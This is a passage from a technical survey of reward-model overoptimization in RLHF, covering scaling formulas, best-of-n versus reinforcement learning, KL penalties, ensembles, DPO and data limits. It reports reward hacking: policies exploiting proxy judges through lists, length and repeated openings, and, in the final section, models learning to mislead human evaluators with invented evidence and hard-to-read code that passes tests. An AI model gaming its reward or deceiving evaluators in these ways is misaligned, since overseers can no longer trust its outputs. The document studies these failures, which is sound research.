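1 + n/(n + 1) − 2n/(n + 10) + 3n/(n + 100)

This rises from 1.35 at n = 1 to 1.39 at n = 2, falls to 1.12 at n = 20, and then rises above 1.39.

The conclusion does hold if the average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy rank increases. For example, outputs might get better up to the top 1% and then get worse. The single peak in the 2022 curves suggests that, on average, the proxies' errors followed a simple pattern like this. A proxy with more complicated errors could produce a second rise, which a developer who stopped at the first peak would miss.

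### Proxy scores without a formula

Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. For best-of-n, the proxy score looks almost proportional to d, but a straight line fits poorly because the curve bends slightly downward. Fitting the two gold-score formulas instead gave much smaller values of β for best-of-n, and for both optimizers, these fits consistently underestimated the proxy scores when extrapolated to larger distances. The proxy scores eventually seem to grow roughly in proportion to d, as Bai and colleagues had found, but the curve bends near the start. A few very small reward models and datasets also gave unusual results.

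The bend under best-of-n suggests that very high proxy scores were rarer than a normal distribution would imply. If the proxy scores for each prompt were normally distributed, the average gain per unit of d would rise slightly with n, from 1.29 standard deviations at n = 4 to 1.35 at n = 60,000, but the curve bends the other way.

The fitted curves show how the gold score depends on distance, but the researchers lack a formula for the proxy score, so they cannot use their results to predict the shortfall. A developer without a gold model sees only the proxy score and cannot reliably convert it into a gold score using these curves.

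### Reinforcement learning compared with best-of-n

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to reach the point where the score began to fall. With the invented coefficients, best-of-n raises the gold score by 1.25 at 6.25 nats, and reinforcement learning needs about 13.6 nats for the same gain.

One reason is that best-of-n is close to the most efficient method possible by this measure. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, best-of-1,000 raises the average by 3.24 standard deviations at a distance of 5.9 nats, while the best possible policy at that distance would raise it by 3.44. Khalaf and colleagues found that a variant with a random number of samples comes even closer to the optimum. For uniformly distributed proxy scores, its distance is at most 0.007 nats greater than that of the best possible policy with the same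 average score.

Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly linearly. Since best-of-n gets more reward for the same distance, some of the policy's movement in reinforcement learning must do little to raise the proxy score.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, posted six months before the experiment, called best-of-n the "brute force" approach. Compared with reinforcement learning, best-of-n uses fewer nats of KL divergence when the total is small but takes more computation when the total is large.

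The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. For a given proxy, the gold score follows a similar path under both methods, rising and then falling as the proxy score increases. Stiennon and colleagues had seen a similar match with human judges. In the 2022 experiment, though, reinforcement learning at first needs a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and it later reaches a higher peak gold score.

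These results explain why KL divergence cannot serve as a common measure of how much optimization two methods have applied. At 10 nats in the invented example, best-of-n and reinforcement learning have nearly the same gain (1.16 and 1.17). But best-of-n is past its peak, and more samples would make its answers worse, while reinforcement learning is less than halfway to its peak and would benefit from more training. A KL budget chosen for one method would therefore be wrong for the other.

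Gao and colleagues told a reader that they had used KL divergence mainly because earlier work had. Another reader suggested using the entropy of the outputs, which measures how varied they are. The researchers had no data ready to test this, but said that entropy usually falls roughly in a straight line during training and fluctuates more than KL divergence. They expected a similar but noisier curve.

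The proxy score is a better basis for comparing the two methods if both use the same proxy. A developer with a gold model could find the proxy score at which best-of-n's gold score peaks and use it as a first guess for when to stop reinforcement learning. The guess would probably be too low, because reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, and its own gold score peaked higher.

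## How model size, preference data and KL penalties change the curve

To find out what moves the peak, Gao and colleagues repeated their experiment with different proxies, policies, datasets and penalties, mostly changing one factor at a time. Later researchers have run similar experiments with open models. Their results agree well on the effect of reward-model size but poorly on the effect of the KL penalty.

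### Reward-model size

Gao and colleagues first varied only the size of the proxy, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy, so only β changed with size, falling as the proxy grew.

Because α is constant, the reinforcement-learning formula gives every proxy the same gold gain at d = 1, where log d is zero. Larger proxies give a higher gain only beyond that distance. The peak lies at d = exp(α/β − 1), so its position is very sensitive to β. The next table keeps the invented values of α from the earlier example (0.6 for reinforcement learning and 1 for best-of-n) and lowers β.

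| β | KL at the peak, reinforcement learning | Peak gain | KL at the peak, best-of-n | Peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 55 | 1.48 | 6.3 | 1.25 |
| 0.18 | 106 | 1.86 | 7.7 | 1.39 |
| 0.15 | 403 | 3.01 | 11.1 | 1.67 |

Lowering β by 10% almost doubles the KL divergence at the reinforcement-learning peak but raises it by less than a quarter for best-of-n. A developer who estimates β from the early part of a training run would therefore need to do so very precisely to predict where the run will peak. The height of the peak is easier to predict, since the same 10% reduction raises it by about a quarter.

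The logarithmic trend cannot continue forever, because if each doubling of the proxy's size lowers β by a fixed amount, β eventually reaches zero and the peak disappears. The proxies tested in 2022 span about ten doublings, and the largest is half the size of the gold model, so the experiment does not show where the trend would flatten.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the design with open models: proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Most experiments also reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. Larger proxies again led to higher gold scores. The size comparison uses the score at the end of a fixed training budget instead of fitted coefficients. The largest proxy needed twice as many PPO steps because its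 policies improved more slowly. The comparison therefore supports the direction of the 2022 trend but not its logarithmic form.

A newer experiment extends the trend to proxies larger than the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write short stories. Their reward models are language models that read two stories and write a verdict, and a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes serves as the gold model. The policy learns by online direct preference optimization (DPO). It writes two stories for a prompt, the proxy judge picks one, and training makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other.

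When a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained against proxies that gave a verdict directly, the gold judge's average rating of a run's five best snapshots rose from 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter proxy to 1,513 with 8 billion parameters and 1,630 with 14 billion. These ratings use the Elo scale from chess, and the gap between the lowest and highest implies that the gold judge would prefer the higher-rated policy's story about 72% of the time. With proxies that reasoned in writing first, the result was slightly better for the 8-billion-parameter version than for the 14-billion-parameter one (1,488 against 1,437). Each figure comes from a single training run, so this small reversal could be chance.

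### Policy size

Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using a 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same, so the larger policy did not seem to exploit the proxy's weaknesses sooner. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

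Gao and colleagues suggest a possible explanation that treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as Bayesian inference, with the initial policy as the prior. Making the policy larger may then only improve how well it models the human demonstrations it was first trained on, without optimizing the proxy any harder.

Two policies, one five times the size of the other, are weak evidence for a general rule. Pan and colleagues varied the size of their policy networks by a factor of at least a hundred before they saw sudden failures, and the 2022 paper warns that a wider range might reveal a trend. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, nevertheless cite the result as a reason for using a single policy of 410 million parameters, about a third the size of the smaller policy in the original test.

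Later evidence is mixed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. A weak model checked each answer against a list of criteria and rewarded the policy for each criterion met, while a panel of three stronger models checked the same criteria for evaluation. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel. The panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the weak model newly credited during training, and this share grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes. This agrees with the 2022 finding, over a similar range of sizes and with a very different kind of proxy.

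Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked earlier when the proxy was a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about training step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, while the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter policies were still near their best when training ended around step 460. Against a 4-billion-parameter judge that gave only a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy did not peak until step 450.

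These results do not directly contradict the 2022 finding, because they are measured in training steps rather than KL divergence. If larger policies moved farther from their starting point per step, they could peak earlier in training and still peak at the same KL divergence. In the 2022 study, however, the larger policy moved less per step. Raychev and colleagues have KL estimates but draw no quantitative conclusions from them, because an earlier analysis had smoothed some of them in ways the team could not fully reconstruct. It is still unclear whether larger policies peak at a smaller KL divergence.

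### The KL penalty

Many developers use a KL penalty as their main protection against overoptimization. In the 2022 experiment, the penalty did no more than stopping an unpenalized run early would have done. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence, but policies at the same divergence had the same gold score whatever the penalty.

The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. This widened the gap between the two, so Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other runs. They warned that the result might depend heavily on the training settings. PPO's own limit on each update also indirectly slows the policy's movement away from its starting point, and they did not know why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

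Coste and colleagues found that with 25% of labels reversed and a single 44-million-parameter proxy, only a KL penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization, and it noticeably lowered performance. If the penalty were equivalent to early stopping, some weight should stop the policy near its peak with little loss of performance. That weight may lie between the ones they tested.

Combining five proxies trained from different random seeds worked much better. The policy's reward was either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. A KL penalty weight of 0.01 was then enough to prevent overoptimization, with no notable loss of performance. The proxies disagree most on outputs that one of them overrates, so this method discourages those outputs specifically, rather than discouraging all movement away from the initial policy equally, as a KL penalty does.

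The clearest disagreement with the 2022 result is in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues. They trained policies of three sizes to follow instructions, with and without a penalty, and stopped every run early. A language model judged how often each policy's answers beat reference answers.

| Restraint during training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy | 3B policy |
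|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The penalty added between 4 and 9 percentage points, whereas the second and third rows would match if it did nothing beyond early stopping. Part of this gap may come from tuning, since the researchers searched for the best penalty strength at each size and a run without a penalty has no strength to tune. Their training algorithm may also matter. It makes a single update per batch of outputs and so lacks PPO's built-in restraint, which means an explicit penalty can make more difference. Gradient regularization, the method they propose, penalizes steep slopes in the reward as the policy's parameters change, and it did best at all three sizes.

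In a second experiment, Ackermann and colleagues used a gold reward model to judge summaries. They kept the KL penalty but periodically reset its reference point to the current policy. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, the resets gave higher gold scores at a given KL divergence than any fixed penalty they tried, and raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. With the larger of two policies from another model family, the resets made no real difference (82.5% without them and 82.0% with them).

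The improvement is surprising because, in theory, resetting should be no better than using a weaker penalty from the start. The best policy under a penalty of strength λ is proportional to π₀·e^(r/λ). Using that policy as the new reference and optimizing again gives π₀·e^(2r/λ), which is also the best policy for a single round with half the penalty. In practice, weaker penalties did not match resetting, so the path training takes must affect the gold score. The 2022 conclusion that the gold score depends only on KL divergence probably holds for fixed penalties under PPO with that experiment's settings, and does not extend to every way of restraining a policy.

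A weaker KL penalty can also give better results if the policy has not yet reached its peak. Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty built into DPO from 0.1 down to 0.002. In the runs they plotted against KL divergence, the best gold rating rose from 357 at the strongest setting to 1,122 at the weakest. Those runs lasted 260 steps, and a stronger setting might have done better in longer runs.

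### Repeated rounds of fresh labels

A KL penalty does not change the proxy. Developers can instead collect new labels on the policy's latest outputs and train a new proxy, as the Atari researchers and Bai and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much this would help.

Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k rounds, with a new proxy for each, so that each round covers d/k. By the reinforcement-learning formula, one round gains

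(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k))

Adding up k such rounds cancels the 1/k in front:

R = d(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term, βd log k, is the predicted benefit of the extra rounds. With the invented coefficients α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, a single round peaks at a gain of 1.48 when d is 7.39. Covering the same distance would give 2.50 in two rounds and 3.53 in four. Setting the slope to zero puts the new peak at d = k·exp(α/β − 1), which is k times as far out and k times as high as the single-round peak.

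The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so that each new proxy works as well for the current policy as the original proxy did for the initial one. It also assumes that distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k leave the policy at a distance d from where it started. The second assumption is plausible because d grew roughly linearly during unpenalized training.

Even under these assumptions, the formula must fail for large k. Because its slope is infinite at d = 0, it implies that a policy could gain any amount over a fixed distance if the rounds were short enough. Gao and colleagues expected it to break down below some minimum distance per round, which they did not measure. The comparison also favors repeated rounds because, if each proxy needs a full dataset, k rounds use k times as many labels, and those labels would also have improved a single proxy.

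Wolf and colleagues ran the main later test in four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. Each round added gold labels for 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran most versions with eight random seeds.

Fresh labels clearly raised the gold score at large KL divergences. In the first round, the score fell below zero past about 200 nats, but in the fourth it stayed positive at those distances when each round restarted from the initial policy. This was true even when each proxy learned only from the newest labels, so the benefit did not come only from having more data. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. The formula instead predicts a peak that rises in proportion to the number of rounds.

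Restarting from the initial policy was also the most reliable choice, although the formula describes runs in which each round continues from the last. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy and trained only on a sample of the pooled labels, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this partly to falling entropy, which after long optimization left the policy's outputs with too little variety for further training to improve them. Starting each round from a blend of the old starting weights and the newly trained ones gave steadier progress, but the most badly overoptimized runs still did not recover.

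This is evidence against the first assumption, since a round that starts from a damaged policy does not repeat the gains of the original round. But it is not a fair test of the formula, because Wolf and colleagues did not fit βd log k to their data and let each round run well past its peak, while the formula is most useful for many short rounds that stop before the decline. A direct test would divide a fixed total distance into different numbers of short rounds and give every version the same number of labels.

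### Preference data in 2022

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, more preference data generally led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but α and β did not follow the kind of clean trend they had with proxy size.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed little better than chance. Larger proxies did not need much less data than small ones to cross this threshold, although the researchers noted that other internal results at OpenAI disagreed. To check whether the small datasets had merely provided too few training steps, they trained on 2,000 comparisons four times over. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.693 (log 2). Repeating the data barely reduced the loss, from 0.686 after one pass to 0.684 after four, whereas a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave a loss of 0.655.

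"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also found weak evidence that two proxy reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons resist optimization equally well, regardless of their size and the amount of data used to train them. If this holds, the paper's results would be much easier to apply, because anyone can measure held-out loss without optimizing a policy.

Raychev and colleagues have since found a counterexample, measuring accuracy instead of loss. They saved copies of a 4-billion-parameter judge during its training and used each to train a separate policy. A copy with 79.2% accuracy on held-out story pairs produced a better policy than a later copy with 82.3%. A judge can get better at comparing stories from a fixed held-out set while getting worse at comparing the new kinds of stories a policy produces as it trains.

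### A law for the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues took up the missing data law in September 2026. They begin with a simplified model in which every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response an acceptable answer with probability p. The policy sees the results of M comparisons and may move at most K nats from an initial policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Whatever proxy it uses, its average gain over the initial policy cannot exceed

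σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The expression contains two separate limits, one from the KL budget and one from the data, and the smaller one applies.

The proof of the KL limit, σ√(2K), uses a standard inequality from information theory. For any function f of the chosen response, its average under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old policy. Let f be t times the response's reward above the mean, for some positive number t. Under the initial policy, the reward is normally distributed, so the logarithm equals t²σ²/2. If the new policy's average gain is Δ, then

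tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and so Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and their sum is σ√(2K). The true reward is therefore bounded by the same square-root growth that Bai and colleagues observed in proxy scores.

The data limit comes from counting the responses that the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are acceptable answers to a given prompt. They give no information about any other response, so choosing one gives an average reward. At best, the policy finds the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected maximum of m such draws is at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among roughly √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking of them. The policy then picks the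 highest-ranked acceptable answer its budget allows. For large K and M, the upper and lower limits differ by a factor of at most about √2.

The result implies that the allowed KL divergence, K, should grow like log(pM). Once K exceeds the data limit, increasing it further cannot raise the ceiling. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so n, the number of samples per answer, can grow roughly in proportion to the number of preference comparisons.

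The log(pM) budget needs more care with reinforcement learning, which uses KL much less efficiently. With 4,000 comparisons, the data limit is at most √(2 × 9) standard deviations, and the KL limit reaches that value at 9 nats. Wolf and colleagues' policies, trained on about that much pooled data, kept their advantage over the alternatives between 50 and 200 nats. A budget of log(pM) nats would have stopped their training very early.

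### Testing the data law

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. These were split into 300 separate pairs per prompt, giving 300,000 comparisons in all. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they found the highest gold gain each proxy reached under best-of-n.

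With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy and exact labels, they fitted ten such peaks with a constant plus a multiple of a function of M. R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) was 0.992 for √(log M), 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The experiment therefore rules out growth as fast as a power of M such as √M. Increasing the data five-hundredfold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

The evidence for the square root itself is much weaker. Plain log M fits the same peaks almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, and fits slightly better with noisy labels (0.954 against 0.951). The two are hard to distinguish because √(log M) is nearly a straight line when plotted against log M over this range, departing from the line between its endpoints by at most about 4% of its total rise. Paired tests did favor the square root for the larger proxies with exact labels. Under a second method, which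 reweights the sampled responses by their proxy scores, the R² for the 4-billion-parameter proxy was 0.970 with √(log M) and 0.963 with log M.

The gains from increasing M may come from a greater variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. The researchers kept 300 comparisons per prompt and enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. They reweighted or selected existing responses instead of training policies, and they did not fit the predicted dependence on K.

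A deeper mismatch is that the theory assumes independent rewards, which cannot account for the growth observed in the experiment. Each response appears in only one comparison, so if rewards were independent, a proxy could learn only whether that response had won or lost once. A winner's expected reward is 0.56σ above average, so no policy could gain more than 0.56σ, however many comparisons there were. The proxies would also have learned nothing about the 128 new prompts. That growth must come from features that good answers share across prompts, which the theory reduces to the single number p. The formula summarizes the measurements well, but the proof does not explain why real proxies follow it.

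### A plateau or a fall

In the proof, the average true reward cannot fall after it levels off. The ceiling alone does not guarantee this. It follows from the choice of proxy, which scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. Averaged over the possible rewards and data, any policy's true reward therefore equals its proxy reward. A larger KL budget only adds policies to choose from, so the best achievable proxy reward never goes down, and neither does the average true reward.

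With a proxy that gives correct expected values, the true score under best-of-n rises with n or levels off. This is a counterexample to Khalaf and colleagues' claim that the true score inevitably rises and then falls under best-of-n and similar methods.

Ordinary reward models are trained to maximize the likelihood of the labels, not to give such expected values. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proves that fitting a reward model this way to limited data leads to overoptimization. To see why, suppose, as an extreme case, that a response appears in only one comparison and wins. The likelihood keeps increasing as the response's score rises, so the best-fitting score is infinite, and a strong enough optimizer will always choose that response. The expected-value proxy would score it only 0.56σ above average and would prefer a response that had won many comparisons.

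Real reward models apply what they learn from one response to others, and their training ends before any score becomes infinite, so their errors are milder. But the same kind of error could turn the plateau into a decline. The 2026 law describes how the height of the peak grows with data, but the steepness of the fall after it still has to be measured, as it was in 2022.

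## Tests with other optimizers, other judges and people

The 2022 curves come from one family of models, one collection of prompts and one judge. Gao and colleagues saw similar curves with WebGPT's questions but reported no fits for them. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall in the gold model's score with OPT, a family of open models, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Both experiments kept the original design, while harder tests change the optimizer or the judge, or involve people again.

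### Training on preferences without a reward model

Raychev and colleagues trained their story-writing policies with DPO, using a proxy to label new pairs of stories. DPO can also learn from a fixed set of human comparisons, with no reward model at all. Its derivation starts from the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength λ, which is proportional to π₀·e^(r/λ), and solves for the reward:

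r(x, y) = λ log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels when a judge compares two outputs for the same prompt. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss therefore gives a loss that contains only the policy:

loss = −log σ(z), where z = λ log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − λ log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]

The policy never queries a proxy on its new outputs, so it is not obvious that it should overoptimize at all.

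Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it does. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO uses the loss (z − 1)², which pulls z towards 1 from either side. SLiC uses max(0, 1 − z), which pushes z up only until it reaches 1. They ran each method at seven values of λ, where a smaller λ lets the policy move farther. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, and they used the models' win rate in place of the gold score.

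With DPO, IPO and SLiC, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. The 1-billion-parameter models moved farthest from their starting point and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter models declined less, and with IPO the largest model showed little or no decline. Many runs with a loose constraint peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data. DPO and SLiC gave similar curves with a different 2-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data.

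The 2022 reinforcement-learning formula, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, fitted these win rates about as well as a quadratic in d, which is the form of the 2022 best-of-n formula. Both had about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. The fits therefore support using d as the horizontal axis, but they don't show which of the two formulas is better. Noise may be part of the reason, since a win rate near 50% on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

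Answer length explains some of the decline. Rafailov and colleagues regressed log(π/π₀), which is the implied reward up to a constant factor, on output length. Length accounted for much more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and for more under a tight KL constraint than under a loose one. They suggest that a policy with little capacity or a tight KL constraint relies on the simplest feature in the data. But correcting for length in the training objective did not remove the rise and fall, and may have made it worse, so the policies must have been exploiting other features too.

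They explain the decline by arguing that the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, equally likely at the start, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons between the first and the second. The loss depends only on the ratio of those two probabilities and is lowest when they are equal. A policy that gives the outputs 49%, 49% and 2% therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1%, 1% and 98%, although no labeler saw the third output. Real prompts have far more unlabeled outputs. Training can push probability onto them without raising the loss, so lower loss or higher accuracy on the comparisons is a poor guide to quality. Among models of the same size, neither predicted the win rate.

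### Ensembles and the errors their members share

Human labels are noisier than a gold model's, and the noise seems to contribute to overoptimization. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) simulated human annotators with prompted language models. Labels from a single prompt agreed well with the majority of three people, but reward models trained on them did not reproduce the strong overoptimization seen with human labels. The simulation matched the human result only after the researchers mixed several simulated annotators and flipped some labels at random. They suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which a policy can exploit more easily. Overoptimization doesn't require noise, since it also occurred with the noiseless 2022 labels, but a proxy trained on human labels probably fails sooner than an experiment without noise would suggest.

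An ensemble of reward models should help if its members make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of five proxies worked well under both best-of-n and PPO. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles improved the final best-of-n gold score by about 30% over a single proxy when the labels were clean and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or penalizing disagreement, prevented any decline in the gold score up to n = 12,500, but a plain average did not when the labels were noisy. In the PPO runs with noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized their average, but only by about 20% when the reward included a penalty for disagreement.

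Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy into five reward models that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, but they diverged under optimization. When used to select the best of 16 outputs, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different outputs more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often and overrated more of the same outputs.

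An ensemble is more useful when its members are pretrained separately. With the largest reward models, best-of-n summaries beat the initial policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with five pretrained separately. A still larger T5 model judged these comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the judge's score fell most often with single reward models. With separately pretrained ensembles, it fell only when the members were the smallest size.

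Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that every member of an ensemble rewarded, and found several:

- An assistant trained to be helpful began to answer in lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data had this format, whether labelers had preferred or rejected them. After training against the ensemble the share was roughly 50%.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post.
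- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

The list habit is the most instructive example because the labels showed no visible preference for lists. The reward models must have extrapolated in the same direction once the policy's outputs no longer resembled their training data. An ensemble's uncertainty is measured by how much its members disagree, so it can't reveal an error they all share.

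Averaging reward models cannot remove the error they share. Suppose each model's error has a shared part and an independent part, each with variance 1. A single model's error then has a variance of 2. Averaging five models divides only the independent part's variance by five, so the total falls to 1.2, and adding more models can't bring it below 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result. As an ensemble grows, the optimized policy converges to the one that suits the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

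Part of the disagreement between the two ensemble studies comes from how they defined quality. Coste and colleagues took both their labels and their final scores from one gold model. If that model and all five proxies gave higher scores to answers with lists, more lists would have counted as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues read the outputs and counted the lists and numbers in them, so they could find faults that none of their reward models penalized.

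### Judges that write their verdicts

Raychev and colleagues' proxy judges had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Some gave their verdicts directly and were trained on examples of correct verdicts. Others reasoned first and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict. The 32-billion-parameter gold judge supplied the labels for both.

On a fixed set of human-written story pairs, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the direct judges did at every size, but they were usually worse as training signals. The table gives the highest gold rating that a policy reached with a direct judge, minus the highest it reached with a reasoning judge of the same size.

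| Policy (parameters) | Judge (parameters) | Advantage of the direct judge (Elo points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
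| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The direct judge did better in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval excludes zero. The intervals account for the sampling of comparisons between stories but not for variation between training runs.

Policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for the other policies. In one run where the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, the judge's rating of the policy rose from about 1,810 to 1,970 between steps 320 and 460, while the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

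The reversal may be due partly to the shift to new kinds of stories and partly to which pairs each judge gets wrong. Some wrong verdicts can change the policy much more than others, so two judges with the same error rate can affect it differently. Raychev and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause, since their comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the training method.

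They also warn that the ranking depends on the gold judge, which itself gives direct verdicts and belongs to the same model family as the proxies. The gold judge matched the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories, but nobody compared its verdicts with people's on the stories the policies wrote. On those stories, the gold judge and the direct proxies might have similar preferences because of their common origin.

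A small check with a different judge gives some reason to doubt the gold judge's ratings. Raychev and colleagues took the best-rated snapshots from two settings, both with a 4-billion-parameter policy and with a judge of either 4 or 14 billion parameters, and had a 235-billion-parameter model compare 40 pairs of stories from each setting. The policies trained by direct judges won 42 of the 80 comparisons. The researchers call this inconclusive, which is fair as a test of which kind of judge is better, but the result is more informative about the gold judge. Its ratings favored the policies trained by direct judges by 135 and 269 points, which imply win rates of 69% and 82%, or about 60 wins in 80. The advantage was therefore much smaller under the second judge than the gold ratings imply, though part of the difference may come from the second judge's different instructions and from the use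 of gold ratings to choose the snapshots.

High gold ratings also went to a policy with a fault that most readers would notice. When the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best-rated policy began with the same line. A judge that compares only one pair of stories at a time cannot penalize repetition across the whole set.

### What training does to human judgment

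Gao and colleagues concede a gap between what labelers choose and what they want, which would remain even if the gold model matched people perfectly. Their example is a robotic hand, trained on human feedback in 2017, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap on tasks with known answers. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program, and a set of tests determined whether it was correct. The researchers trained the models with PPO on rewards that resemble ordinary human feedback. For the questions, they used either a reward model trained on human judgments of similar arguments or a general one trained on votes from a public chatbot-comparison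 site. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each question, and ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgments.

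| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

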